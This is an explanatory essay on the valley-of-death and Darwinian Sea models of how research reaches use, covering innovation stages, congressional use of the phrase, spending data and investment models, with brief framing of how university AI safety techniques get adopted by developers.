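# The Valley of Death and the Darwinian Sea: Two Models of How Research Reaches Use, and How They Fit AI Safety Techniques

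## Invention, innovation and the stages between them

The valley of death and the Darwinian Sea are two models of what happens to a research result between the laboratory and practical use. In the older model, the valley of death, results fail to reach use because money runs short partway along. In *Between Invention and Innovation*, Branscomb and Auerswald (2002) proposed replacing it with the Darwinian Sea, in which many ideas and backers compete for money and other scarce things. Lewis Branscomb was a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, and Philip Auerswald is an economist. They had commercial products in mind because they wrote for the Advanced Technology Program, a US government scheme that shared the cost of risky industrial research. Methods for making AI systems safer face a similar problem, since they too often start in universities and protect nobody until the companies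 that run those systems use them.

Both models are attempts to explain why most research results are never used. Kline and Rosenberg noted in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market. Many of them were technically sound. Thomas Edison's first invention was a machine that tallied votes in Congress almost instantly, but several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted. Inventions can also fail commercially after they reach customers. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but its fuel cost at least fifteen times as much per passenger mile.

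A low rate of use does not by itself mean that anything has gone wrong, because some inventions deserve to fail. The loss of worthwhile inventions does need explaining, but it is hard to study because it happens at a stage that few people have observed closely. Auerswald and Branscomb (2003), in *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas*, thought that scholars understood both the research enterprise and corporate management reasonably well, but called the transition between them "highly complex, poorly documented, and little studied".

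### Invention and innovation

Branscomb and Auerswald define an invention as a commercially promising idea for a product or service that is based on new science or technology and that its owner can protect, though not necessarily with a patent. An invention is knowledge of how to make something. An innovation is the successful entry of a product based on that knowledge into a particular market.

They also give a wider definition, in which innovation is the "successful implementation (in commerce or management)" of a technical idea new to the institution creating it. By this definition, a manufacturer that devises and uses a better way of inspecting its own goods has innovated, even if it never sells the method.

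The point at which an invention becomes an innovation is partly a matter of judgement. Kenneth Nussbacher of Affymetrix, a company that makes DNA chips for genetic analysis, suggested two tests at one of Branscomb and Auerswald's workshops. An invention has become an innovation if customers are paying for the technology in some form, even if not yet for the final product, or if knowledgeable outsiders are willing to invest real money in it. By the first test, Affymetrix's technology became an innovation in 1994, when another biotechnology firm paid the company to try it on a particular problem, although Affymetrix did not begin selling its chips until 1996.

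The first of two technical milestones between invention and innovation is proof of principle. A team reaches it by showing, in a research setting, that a model of the product performs a function that could meet a market need if someone could make the product in quantity, cheaply and reliably enough. The work of meeting those conditions is still to come.

The team reaches the second milestone, reduction to practice, when it has a working model built to fixed specifications with processes similar to those needed for full-scale production. The design must also allow for enough variation that a factory could make reliable products. The inventor can then tell an investor what the product will cost, when it will be ready and who will buy it.

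The solar cells of Energy Conversion Devices (ECD), a materials company in Troy, Michigan, show how far apart proof of principle and reduction to practice can be. In the 1970s ECD began work on a thin-film cell of amorphous silicon, which is silicon without a regular crystal structure. By 1979 it had laboratory-sized prototypes. This was roughly proof of principle, since the cells worked but nobody knew whether a factory could produce them at a sensible price. ECD's solution was a "roll-to-roll" process, in which a strip of stainless steel travels through a row of separate vacuum chambers while the machine deposits the thin layers of the cell one after another. A joint venture with the oil company Standard Oil, formed in 1981, built a pilot plant to test the process. Reduction to practice came with a later joint venture, United Solar, which refined the process enough to run a production line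 with a capacity of five megawatts of cells a year.

The innovation, meaning what reached the market, included flexible roofing shingles that generate electricity. *Popular Science* gave them an award in 1996, seventeen years after the laboratory prototypes. Branscomb and Auerswald put the usual time from invention to innovation at up to a decade, so ECD took unusually long.

### Five stages and who pays for them

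Branscomb and Auerswald divide the whole path into five stages. Among the funders in the table, angel investors are wealthy individuals who put their own money into very young firms. Venture capital funds invest other people's money in young firms and aim to sell their stake at a profit. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a US programme that, at the time, set aside 2.5% of what federal agencies spent on buying research and granted it to small companies in two main phases.

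| Stage | What happens | What exists at the end | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Scientists add to the knowledge on which later ideas rest | A research base | Federal science agencies, corporate research budgets |
| 2. Proof of concept | A team shows that a device or process works in the laboratory | An invention | Much the same sources, with first-phase SBIR grants |
| 3. Early-stage technology development | Engineers settle the specification and the production process, and estimate the cost | A business case that an investor can check | Angel investors, corporations, second-phase SBIR grants |
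| 4. Product development | The firm starts production and marketing | An innovation | Venture capital |
| 5. Production and marketing | The firm sells in quantity | A viable business, with returns for investors | Corporate venture funds, sales of shares, commercial loans |

The passage from invention to innovation includes both the third and fourth stages, because the product does not reach the market until the end of the fourth. Branscomb and Auerswald nevertheless concentrate on the third. Before a business case exists, the project is too applied for most science agencies and too uncertain for most investors. Once there is a business case, ordinary investors know how to judge it.

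They estimate very roughly that between $5.4 billion and $37.5 billion went into this middle stage in the United States in 1998, depending on how strictly one defines it. On either definition, most of the money came from corporations, angel investors and the federal government. Venture capital funds put in at most $0.8 billion of the $16.8 billion they invested that year, though many people think of them as the natural backers of new technology. The shares are probably more reliable than the totals, but both relied on a good deal of judgement, and the figures are now very old.

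ECD's backers fit the table only loosely. The company began with its own money. The oil company Arco then took out what was essentially a research licence, but withdrew in 1982 because the market for solar power was too small to interest it. The venture with Standard Oil ended after British Petroleum took that company over. Canon paid $15 million for a licence and in 1990 became ECD's partner in United Solar. In 2000 the manufacturer Bekaert committed $84 million, part of which went to buy Canon out. ECD also had federal energy and defence contracts. No venture fund appears in this account, and two of the partners left for reasons that had little to do with whether the cells worked.

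### The linear model and what managers made of it

The five stages refine an older scheme, the linear model of innovation. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) summarises it as a sequence that starts with basic research, moves on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. The model's origins are obscure, but in a seminar on the same subject Godin traced it to W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who in the 1940s and 1950s took up Joseph Schumpeter's ideas about innovation and analysed the process as a series of steps.

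If discoveries flow downstream by themselves, as the model assumes, a government can pay for basic science and leave the rest to companies. Branscomb and Auerswald say American policy rested on roughly this assumption until the 1980s. Then Japanese firms successfully challenged American ones in a range of high-technology industries, and some leading American companies embarrassed themselves by failing to develop inventions from their own laboratories.

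Kline and Rosenberg argue that linear models get the causes of innovation wrong. They cite a tally of more than 1,000 successful innovations, in which almost three-quarters began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a perceived technical opportunity. Because the tally leaves out failures, it doesn't show whether starting from a need makes success more likely, but it is evidence against the idea that innovation normally begins with a discovery for which people then seek an application.

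Information also travels backwards. Britain had a commercial jet, the Comet, about two years before the United States did, but the American jets that followed won the market. Boeing did best, partly because it quickly corrected its early mistakes about the size and range its new aircraft needed. A purely linear model leaves out this kind of correction, in which a firm returns to the design after learning from its users.

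Godin attributes much of the model's persistence to official statistics. Governments count research spending as basic research, applied research or development, and people keep thinking in the categories for which they have numbers. These categories also caused difficulty for Branscomb and Auerswald. "Applied research" covers both original work with a use in view and the routine application of things already known, and the official figures do not separate the two. This is one reason their estimate for the middle stage has such a wide range.

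They kept the stages anyway, but had the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton try them out on research managers. The fullest account is *Understanding Private-Sector Decision Making for Early-Stage Technology Development*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the Advanced Technology Program, published in 2005. Between July 2001 and January 2002, the consultants conducted 39 interviews, 31 with companies in eight industries and eight with venture capital firms. They sent background material in advance and asked the companies to break down their research budgets across the first four stages.

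Most of the managers accepted the classification, but many objected to arranging the stages in a straight line and said the process had become more like a web. They said an innovation can need several streams of research running in parallel, and a project may loop back through any of the stages or depend on work outside the company. The technology chief of a large machinery maker said that companies are sometimes surprised to find a supposedly proven technology less developed than they had thought, which is one way a project returns to an earlier stage. An executive in the disk drive industry said that at some point no single company can solve the next problem.

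The managers' objections to the framework are better evidence than their acceptance of it. The consultants found the companies largely through existing contacts, and the managers had the framework explained to them before they gave an opinion, but their complaints about its simplicity seem to have been their own. The cases also support those complaints. ECD developed its cell and the machinery for making it at the same time, and Canon first approached ECD because Canon was using amorphous silicon in photocopiers. General Electric used the same material in a digital X-ray detector. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, GE began work on digital detectors at its own research centre and obtained 80 patents from the work. About seven years after starting, GE began cooperating with EG&G, a company with long experience of the material, and transferred its research there. EG&G completed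 the technology and began building the factory. The stages are still useful as a list of the work that has to be done, but they are a poor guide to the order in which it happens or who does it.

Software fitted the scheme worst. The six software companies in NIST's sample spent almost none of their research budgets on early-stage technology development and almost all on product development. The report attributes this to the fact that even creative software mostly uses established languages and tools, which leaves little new technology to reduce to practice. Six companies are weak evidence about the software industry of 2001, and weaker evidence about AI now, and the sample did not include Microsoft, Sun or Oracle. Still, the result is a reason for caution about applying the scheme to software, because the third stage, with its production processes and product costs, makes most sense for manufactured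 goods.

In AI, a frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, together with the software that serves it to users. A frontier developer is a company that trains and deploys such systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, or for detecting when it might. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using a filter to check its answers. A developer can use such a technique in its product without ever selling it, so the wider definition of innovation, which includes management, fits better than one based on entry to a market. That definition needs adjusting because Branscomb and Auerswald speak of an idea new to the institution that creates it, whereas an academic technique starts in a university and has to end up in a company. The test here is therefore whether the developer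 uses the technique, wherever the idea came from. Adoption means documented use in training, testing or serving a deployed system. Citations in a developer's paper do not count, nor do experiments on models that never reach users. A developer may use a technique without saying so, in which case any count of adoptions will be too low.

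## The valley of death as a shortage of money in the middle stage

According to the valley of death model, money is harder to find in early-stage technology development, the third of the five stages, than in the stages before or after it, and worthwhile projects fail as a result. The phrase caught on in Washington after 1998, often among people who wanted the government to pay for this stage, although the report that made the phrase famous had argued against doing so.

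### Ehlers and the 1998 report

Vernon Ehlers, a congressman from Michigan, was the first research physicist elected to Congress, according to the National Academies. He led a study of science policy that the Speaker of the House had requested in 1997. The House Committee on Science released the study as *Unlocking Our Future* on 24 September 1998, and the full House approved it two weeks later.

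The phrase occurs in a chapter called *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*. "Mid-level" research comes between basic science and product development, and turns a scientific result into a technology and then into something a company can sell. The committee wanted companies to pay for this work, since they would keep the profits. But it worried that global competition and impatient shareholders were pushing them towards research with a quick return, while the government needed its limited funds for basic science. The committee wrote that the gap between the research government funded and the research companies funded had always existed but was "becoming wider and deeper", and that others had already named it the Valley of Death.

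One company did pay for mid-level research on strained silicon, a technique that spaces silicon atoms further apart so that circuits perform better. According to Scientific American's *How to Unlock Life-Changing Technologies Now Waiting in the Labs* (2013), the idea started at Cornell University in the late 1980s, and AT&T's Bell Laboratories then put significant resources into it without knowing whether it would be profitable. The lead researcher founded a company in 1996, and it took another seven years and millions of dollars before Intel launched a processor using the technique.

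The committee proposed several ways to cross the valley, including tax policies that favour investment in start-ups, a permanent tax credit for research, and partnerships between universities, companies and state governments. It rejected direct federal funding, arguing that this would take money from basic research and that the shortage was too large for the government to cover alone. It also thought the market was the best way to judge new technologies.

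Seven years later, Charles Wessner, who directed the National Academies' work on technology and innovation, used the image for the opposite cause. In *An Assessment of Federal Funding for Private Research and Development* (2005), he credited the phrase to Ehlers while urging a Senate subcommittee to keep the Advanced Technology Program, which gave federal money directly to companies. His diagram had federally funded research on one side, product development on the other, and the words "No Capital" in between.

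Ehlers popularised the phrase but did not coin it. Ferguson (2014), in *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death in U.S. University Technology Transfer*, traces it to a 1991 primer that the Mohawk Research Corporation wrote for the Department of Energy, where it meant the period in which a new product loses money. He also quotes Frank and colleagues, whose 1996 description is closer to Ehlers's meaning. They described a developer who has shown that a technology works but cannot finance scaling it up and manufacturing it. The government considers the technology too applied to support, and private investors hold back because nobody has yet put it to use.

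### What the claim assumes

The argument needs four premises:

1. Development runs in stages, in roughly the same order each time.
2. Money is available for research at the start and for product development at the end.
3. Money is scarcer in the middle, compared with what projects there need.
4. At least some of the projects that die there were worth finishing.

The research managers whom Booz Allen Hamilton interviewed had already questioned whether the stages happen in order, though the argument can still hold if projects sometimes return to an earlier stage. Few people dispute that money is available for the early and late stages.

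Scarcity in the middle stage is harder to show. Wessner pointed out that American venture capital funds invested $20.9 billion in 2004, but only $346 million of it, less than 2%, went to firms at the start-up or seed stage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because venture funds were never the main backers of early work. Branscomb and Auerswald report that entrepreneurs in many settings had trouble raising between $200,000 and $2 million, even though venture funds held over $70 billion in uninvested money in 2002. So the complaint was that money was available but did not reach these projects. Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007), in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, offer an economic explanation of why funding might dip at this stage.

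The argument depends mostly on the premise that good projects die, which usually gets the least support. KTDRR, a US centre for disability research, reproduces a version of the diagram whose title says the valley is where many "good" ideas die. Some investors disagree. In AFCEA's *Valley of Death Phase Is Necessary*, the venture capitalist Gordon Daugherty agrees that young firms want far more capital than is available, but says that the good and great ones get it and the so-so ones die. He considers this natural, though he is describing choices that investors like him make.

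Wessner's best evidence is that 70% of the companies that applied to the Advanced Technology Program in 1998 and were turned down had not gone ahead with their projects a year later. This suggests that funding affected whether the projects went ahead, but not that they were worth doing, since a company might sensibly drop a weak project if it had to pay the whole cost.

In *Understanding, Modeling, and Accelerating the Development and Diffusion of New Energy Technologies*, Weyant and Vallario (2009) thought energy technology suffered from "not enough births" rather than too many deaths. If so, there would be few good projects for extra middle-stage money to rescue.

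### Three gaps with one name

The National Research Council's *Accelerating Technology Transition* (2004) said that "valley of death" had become "an icon" for the difficulty of getting proven technologies into use. The phrase covered at least three different problems.

Ehlers used "valley of death" to mean the gap between research grants and private capital. A project falls into it because funders support only certain kinds of work. This can happen to a professor who has never started a company and so has no business running at a loss.

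In the Mohawk primer, the valley of death is a start-up's period of negative cash flow, from the start of product development until sales turn a profit. Investors sometimes call its shape a J-curve. Nearly every new technology company goes through it, including well-funded ones. A firm with $10 million in the bank that spends $3 million a year before its first sale is in the valley, but it isn't short of money. The losses are an investment and are a problem only if the firm can't cover them.

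The third gap comes later, at full-scale demonstration. Clean Energy Group's *Crossing the Valley of Death* uses the phrase for the financing that a clean energy technology needs to reach commercial scale. The technology already works in a pilot plant, but its developers lack the money for a full-sized one. Hartley's study of new energy technologies similarly distinguishes an early stage, which consists largely of research spending, from a commercial stage, which requires physical capital. SJVCEO, a Californian clean energy group, reported that the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in Oakland, called the early gap the "technological" valley and the later one the "commercialization" valley.

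Frank and colleagues mix these senses. They place the failure late, at scale-up and manufacturing, but explain it as Ehlers does, by what the government and private investors each refuse to fund.

The remedies differ too. A small grant might let a university team prove that its process works, but it would cover a negligible share of the cost of a power plant. To help with that cost, Clean Energy Group suggested, among other things, insurance against a technology's failure to perform and a government-backed finance body. Neither would be much use to a team that still has no business case. Branscomb and Auerswald set out to replace the claim about the gap between research grants and private capital.

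### Hargadon's objection

Andrew Hargadon, who teaches technology management at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Into the Valley of Death* (2010) that it is dangerous to build policy on the image. He was writing when the US government was putting large sums into clean energy. He complained that the image leads people to confuse how companies fail with why they fail.

He compares blaming a shortage of money to saying that most patients die of heart or lung failure. This is true, but doctors learn very little from it, so they also record what led to the failure. Almost every failed venture runs out of money, but the earlier cause may be that the market wasn't ready, the technology couldn't be scaled up, or the managers made bad decisions. Public money can keep such a company going without fixing these problems, and may even hide the mistakes.

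Hargadon thinks young companies often need cash less than they need knowledge, experience, and contacts who can help them find customers, partners and staff. This matters particularly in energy, where regulators and large incumbents set the terms of competition in places newcomers cannot easily see. He notes that "the valley of Death" comes from Tennyson's poem about the Charge of the Light Brigade, a charge in which 278 of 607 cavalrymen were killed or wounded within moments. They died because of their commanders' poor intelligence and muddled orders, not because they lacked courage.

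Hargadon is right that a count of companies that ran out of money is not evidence for the valley of death, because the count would be much the same if they had all deserved to fail. But he gives no figures on how often the earlier causes he lists were to blame, and a shortage of money could itself be the earlier cause in some cases. He defines the valley by a start-up's losses, so his examples are all companies. As an alternative, he proposes programmes that offer training and contacts, but he supports this with only two examples from his own university and gives no evidence that the programmes' graduates did better.

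### How Congress used the phrase

Ferguson's doctoral dissertation at the University of Southern Mississippi is the fullest attempt to check the claim against data. He first asked what politicians meant by the valley of death, and then whether spending figures supported what they said.

For the first part he searched the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in both houses, from January 1991 to November 2013. He found the phrase 118 times. In 84 cases it was about innovation, and most of the other 34 concerned battles or tributes to soldiers. None of those 84 came before 2001, so the House seems to have approved the 1998 report without anybody mentioning the valley by name.

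Of the 84 uses, 61 linked the valley to a shortage of funding, and 48 of those placed the shortage in the middle stages of development. Another 20 attributed the valley to market conditions such as risk or limited demand, and three gave no cause.

Use of the phrase rose when programmes were up for renewal. It appeared 13 times in 2005, when Congress was debating the Advanced Technology Program, and 16 times in 2009 and 14 times in 2011, when the Small Business Innovation Research programme needed reauthorising. It did not appear in 2002 or 2003. Ferguson noticed that the case for the small business programme had changed. Congress created it in 1982 so that small firms would solve technical problems for government agencies, but members later defended it as a bridge across the valley.

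These counts are good evidence that the phrase was useful to people defending budgets, but weaker evidence of what members of Congress believed, since anyone arguing for a funding programme is likely to talk about funding. Ferguson also sorted the passages largely by keywords, so having "between", "bridge" or "market" near the phrase was enough for a passage to count as middle-stage. One of his middle-stage examples is a 2008 remark by Senator Jeff Bingaman about technologies that have worked at pilot scale and are ready for commercial-scale demonstration. That is the later gap, so the middle-stage count probably mixes at least two of the three senses.

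### Ferguson's spending test

Ferguson then used National Science Foundation figures for 1998 to 2011 to compare federally funded university research with research that companies paid for themselves. The table gives yearly averages in 2005 dollars, with each sector's percentage split in brackets.

| | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | $20.1 billion (76%) | $5.2 billion (20%) | $1.2 billion (4%) |
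| Industry | $8.6 billion (4%) | $38.1 billion (19%) | $159.6 billion (77%) |
| Combined | $28.7 billion (12%) | $43.4 billion (19%) | $160.8 billion (69%) |

Plotting the percentages produces the familiar valley. The university line starts high and falls, the industry line starts low and climbs, and the valley is where they cross, in applied research. But percentages give the two sectors equal weight, although industry spent nearly eight times as much. In dollars, combined spending has no dip because it rises from each stage to the next.

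Ferguson then tried to count only the university research that led to inventions. He multiplied the average number of new inventions universities recorded each year, 14,798, by the average federal grant, about $397,000, to get roughly $6 billion a year. With this figure, the combined split becomes 6:19:75, and universities spend less than industry in all three categories. The estimate is crude because it assumes one grant per invention. Ferguson says the true figure would have to be double his to change the result, but an invention could plausibly draw on two or three grants.

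He concluded that there is no shortage of money specific to the middle stage. Companies invest where they expect the best return for the risk, and most university inventions fall below the return they require. On this view, the inventions in the valley are those that companies rejected for their poor prospects, and a lack of funding is not what made them fail.

Ferguson is right that it is a mistake to infer a valley from the chart's percentages. But his own conclusion does not follow from the dollar amounts, because total spending cannot show whether particular good projects lacked funding.

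Suppose a hundred inventions cost $1 million each to prove, thirty of them deserve to continue, and the next stage costs $10 million each. The thirty need $300 million. If funders provide $150 million, spending rises by half from one stage to the next, about the same rise as in Ferguson's combined figures, but fifteen good projects go unfunded. If only fifteen had deserved to continue, the same $150 million would have been exactly enough.

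Most of the money in the middle column is also closed to outsiders such as university researchers. Industry accounts for $38.1 billion of it, and companies spend heavily on improving what they already sell. Branscomb and Auerswald's consultants estimated that only about 9% of corporate research spending went to early-stage technology development, less than half the share listed as applied research in Ferguson's figures.

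It is also doubtful that an invention had poor prospects just because companies declined it. An invention's private value is what it is worth to whoever pays for it, and its social value is what it is worth to everyone, so a project can be a bad investment for any one company and still be well worth finishing. Investors can also misjudge a project's prospects. Ferguson presents his result as support for Branscomb and Auerswald, but they say that the markets which allocate risk capital to early-stage ventures are not efficient. His recommendations are milder than his conclusion. He opposes shifting university grants from basic to applied work, but he would welcome something like a Canadian scheme in which the government shares the cost of a project with a company that contributes at least as much.

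The categories may be the biggest difficulty. Branscomb and Auerswald considered them "of little use" for following an invention to market, because they depend on the researcher's motives rather than the investor's. Ferguson admitted that the data were too coarse to draw the true curve of spending against development, though he thought this did little harm to his findings. Branscomb and Auerswald argue that establishing a real shortfall would require reliable figures for the supply of early-stage money, the demand for it, and the social benefit of funding each additional project. They thought this would be extremely difficult and did not attempt it.

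## An investment model of how a valley forms

People usually explain the valley of death by saying that investors avoid research because it is risky, it takes years, and competitors can copy the results. In a 2007 paper for the US Department of Commerce, Ford and colleagues pointed out that these reasons apply at every stage. The reasons might explain why companies spend too little on research in general, but not why money is scarcer in the middle than at the start or the end. Ford and colleagues argue that the shortage arises because governments fund the start without giving enough thought to who will fund the middle.

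### Why companies spend too little on research

Kenneth Arrow set out the standard account of this underinvestment in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why a competitive market would produce too little of it.

One is risk, because nobody can know beforehand what research will find. Companies can't sensibly insure against failure, since an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread its risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this was only a partial solution.

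Inventors also have trouble collecting the value of what they find. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits, and so does an inventor who then decides to test related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Even selling the result privately is hard, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

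Finally, information costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. Once it exists, everyone should ideally have it for free, but then nobody could profit from producing it.

Because of the last two problems, an invention's private value is usually lower than its social value. Arrow expected the shortfall in spending to be worst for basic research, whose results are mainly useful as a starting point for other research. He concluded that the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to pay. If this explanation were complete, private money would be scarcest at the start and easier to find as a project approached the market, so there would be no valley partway through.

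### Working backwards from the market

Ford and colleagues simplify the path from research to market into three stages. Stage 1 is basic research, stage 2 turns a result into a potentially marketable product, and stage 3 is commercial production.

An entrepreneur has a project and a single investor who can finance all of it. At each stage the work either succeeds, and the project moves on, or fails, and the project ends. The model needs four quantities:

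- V is the project's private value, which the entrepreneur receives only if all three stages succeed.
- I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the costs of the stages.
- r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the returns that the investor demands on the money for each stage, so stage 1 really costs the entrepreneur I₁(1 + r₁).
- P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that each stage succeeds once the project has reached it.

Investors can demand large returns. Ford and colleagues cite a Department of Energy guide that told inventors to expect venture capitalists to want ten times their money within five years, or about 60% a year.

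All the income arrives at the end, so the calculation starts there. At stage 3 the entrepreneur gains V − I₃(1 + r₃) with probability P₃, and otherwise loses I₃(1 + r₃). The expected gain is positive if

V > I₃(1 + r₃) / P₃

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the average cost of a success. If one attempt in four works, each success costs as much as four attempts.

At stage 2 the entrepreneur still has stage 3 to pay for, and must add the cost of stage 2. Only a fraction P₂P₃ of projects at this point will end as products, so the condition becomes

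V > I₃(1 + r₃) / P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂) / (P₂P₃)

The same reasoning gives the condition for starting at all:

V > I₃(1 + r₃) / P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂) / (P₂P₃) + I₁(1 + r₁) / (P₁P₂P₃)

Suppose r is zero throughout, the stages cost $1 million, $5 million and $30 million, and their chances of success are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Decision | Cost of this stage per finished product | Private value needed to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
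| Pay for stage 3 | 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 | $37.5 million |
| Pay for stage 2 | 5 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 12.5 | $50 million |
| Pay for stage 1 | 1 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 12.5 | $62.5 million |

The value needed to justify continuing falls as the project advances, because the money already spent no longer matters and some of the risk has passed. An investor who starts a project for profit, knowing that it is worth more than $62.5 million, will therefore want to continue after every success. Such projects often fail for technical reasons, but they never stall for lack of money.

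Extra risk at stage 2 reduces the number of projects at every stage but still doesn't create a valley. If the investor demands a 60% return there, the cost of stage 2 rises from $5 million to $8 million, and the value needed to start rises to $70 million. A project worth $65 million, which would have gone ahead before, now never begins.

A project with a social value of $100 million and a private value of $45 million is worth doing for society, since $100 million is above $62.5 million, but no private investor will start it. If a government grant pays for stage 1 and the research succeeds, an investor would have to spend $5 million on stage 2 for an even chance of reaching stage 3, where the expected profit is only $6 million. That is an expected loss of $2 million, so the project stalls, even though continuing would bring society an expected net gain of $20 million.

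The same grant would have worked for a project with a private value of $55 million. Investors would not have started that project either, but they would have paid for the rest once stage 1 had succeeded. A single grant programme can therefore help some good results reach the market while others get no further funding, and the difference may be how much of the value an investor can capture rather than the quality of the research.

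### A thousand imaginary projects

Ford and colleagues ran the same calculation on 1,000 imaginary projects with randomly chosen costs, chances of success and values. They compared four ways of deciding which projects to fund.

| Who decides | Projects at stage 1 | At stage 2 | At stage 3 | Innovations | Worthwhile stage 1 successes that get stage 2 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who goes by social value | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% |
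| Investors who go by profit | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 100% |
| The same investors, with costlier money at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 100% |
| A public funder at stage 1, then investors | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 72% |

Left to themselves, investors start 342 projects, or 41% of the worthwhile ones, and produce 27 innovations. When a public funder pays for all 834 worthwhile first stages, the number of innovations rises to 38, but investors take up only 72% of the successes. (Ford and colleagues write in their text that innovations rise "from 38 to 52", but those are the numbers of projects at stage 3.)

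If each project has the same luck in every row, the 164 worthwhile successes divide into 81 that investors would have started anyway, 37 that they take on only because someone else paid for stage 1, and 46 that stall. Because those 46 stall, society loses 15 innovations, the difference between the planner's 53 and the 38 in the last row.

These results don't measure how large any real valley is, because Ford and colleagues drew their numbers from standard statistical distributions and did not intend them to describe the world. Their formulas imply that investors capture, on average, about a quarter of a project's social value. If investors captured nearly all of it, hardly any worthwhile projects would stall. Measuring how often real projects stall requires field evidence, such as what happened to companies that applied for grants.

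The simulation is more useful for showing that a dip in total spending doesn't prove that good projects lack money. The three stages cost an average of 5, 10 and 50 units per project, and the planner spends roughly 4,200 units on stage 1, 1,600 on stage 2 and 3,600 on stage 3. Spending dips at stage 2 even though the planner funds every worthwhile project, because most projects have failed by then and the most expensive stage is still to come.

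### The valley as a by-product

In this model, public research that does a lot of good can create a valley as a side effect. Abolishing the grants would remove the valley, because the stalled projects would never have started, but it would also prevent 11 innovations. So the number of promising results that nobody developed is a poor measure of whether a research programme was worth its cost.

The model offers less support for the policy that Ehlers's committee recommended, because in the model, leaving the middle to companies produces the valley. Ford and colleagues said in a later presentation that the reasons for public investment at stage 1 also apply to stage 2, and that moving some of the money there could shrink the valley.

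Suppose every project in the worked example had a private value of $45 million. A government with $100 million could pay for 100 first stages and get about 20 successes, all of which would stall. It could instead pay for 71 first stages and give the investors in each of the 14 or so successes slightly more than $2 million, enough to cover their expected loss. Five or six products would then reach the market.

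This is a best case, because the government would have to know how much each investor needed, and investors would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Arrow thought a public funder could probably do no better than estimate future returns from past ones. Ford and colleagues did not work out the best way to split a fixed budget, and listed that as the next step for research.

Public funding for stage 2 would not carry every project to completion either. A project with a private value of $30 million would complete stage 2 with public money and then stall at stage 3, because in this model the gap appears wherever public funding ends.

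### Investors who don't know the middle

Public money at stage 1 might also make private money at stage 2 more expensive. In a second model, Ford and colleagues represent an investor's expertise as a point on a line from 0 (basic research) to 1 (commercial production). The further a project lies from that point, the less the investor understands it and the higher the return the investor demands. The extra return grows with the square of the distance.

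Investors choose the point that keeps the expected premium on the whole project as low as possible. If stage 2 lies at x, the best point is

l* = (P₁I₂x + P₁P₂I₃) / (I₁ + P₁I₂ + P₁P₂I₃)

The investor's position is the average of the three stages' positions, weighted by how much the investor expects to spend on each. With the costs and chances used above, and stage 2 halfway along the line, it is 0.7. If the government takes over stage 1, the investor has less need to understand science and moves to 0.875. The distance to stage 2 grows from 0.2 to 0.375, and the premium on stage 2 money becomes about three and a half times as large.

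An investor could acquire a second area of expertise, but stage 2 investments are often too small to repay the cost. This middle stage may also need moderate knowledge of both science and business, which is expensive to combine. Ford and colleagues think this could help explain why venture capital funds have moved towards later and larger investments.

Expensive financing at stage 2 cannot create a valley by itself, as the simulation showed, but it would widen one that public funding had opened. The argument is weaker than the main one because investors move only if public money replaces research they would otherwise have paid for, and much basic research never interested them. Ford and colleagues also concede that a larger supply of stage 1 results could draw investors back towards the middle.

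### How much depends on the assumptions

Ford and colleagues published a journal version in 2009, with Thomas Beard as first author. *Moving towards impact when evaluating research programs* (Wagner and Jordan, 2009), the introduction to that journal issue, called the explanation "new and provocative". The provocative claim is that a valley can occur *only* if somebody at the start ignores later profits. This is much stronger than saying that public research can cause a valley, and it depends on simplifications in the model.

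Investors in the model know the project's value, and every later cost and chance of success, before they spend anything. Some real investors try to look ahead. Ford and colleagues quote an angel investor whose group asks venture capitalists whether they might fund a company later, and declines to invest if they say no. But these forecasts can be wrong. A company might start a project it believes is worth $70 million, succeed at stage 1, and then learn that the true figure is $45 million. It would stop at stage 2 for the same reason as the grant-funded project, even though no public money was involved. Ford and colleagues accept that companies sometimes pay for research that their own business managers don't want, but doubt, without giving evidence, that this could create a significant valley.

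The model also simplifies by assuming a single investor. ECD, the solar cell company, went through several backers, and a company in that position depends on later investors who have not committed to fund it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) showed in *Financing Risk and Innovation* that a sound project can then stall even if everyone involved wants a profit. In their model, a start-up may need several rounds of money, and each investor has to guess whether others will pay for the next round. A start-up that cannot raise money elsewhere also sells for less, because the buyer can bargain harder. For some companies, the fear that later investors won't fund them is therefore self-fulfilling.

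In the example behind their charts, a round of funding costs 100 and has a 50% chance of leading to a sale, at 300 if investors are still funding such companies by then and at 100 if they are not. The company has a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another round. If good and bad markets each have an 80% chance of lasting into the next period, a round for the same technology is worth about 23 more than its cost in a good market and about 35 less than its cost in a bad one.

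Investors could protect the company by giving it more money at the start, but they would lose the chance to quit if the early results were poor. That option is worth most for the most novel projects, so those projects are the most exposed to a bad funding market. Private funding, like public funding, can therefore strand a good project. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf do not explain why projects should run short of money midway between research and use, since a company in their model can meet a bad market whenever it needs more money.

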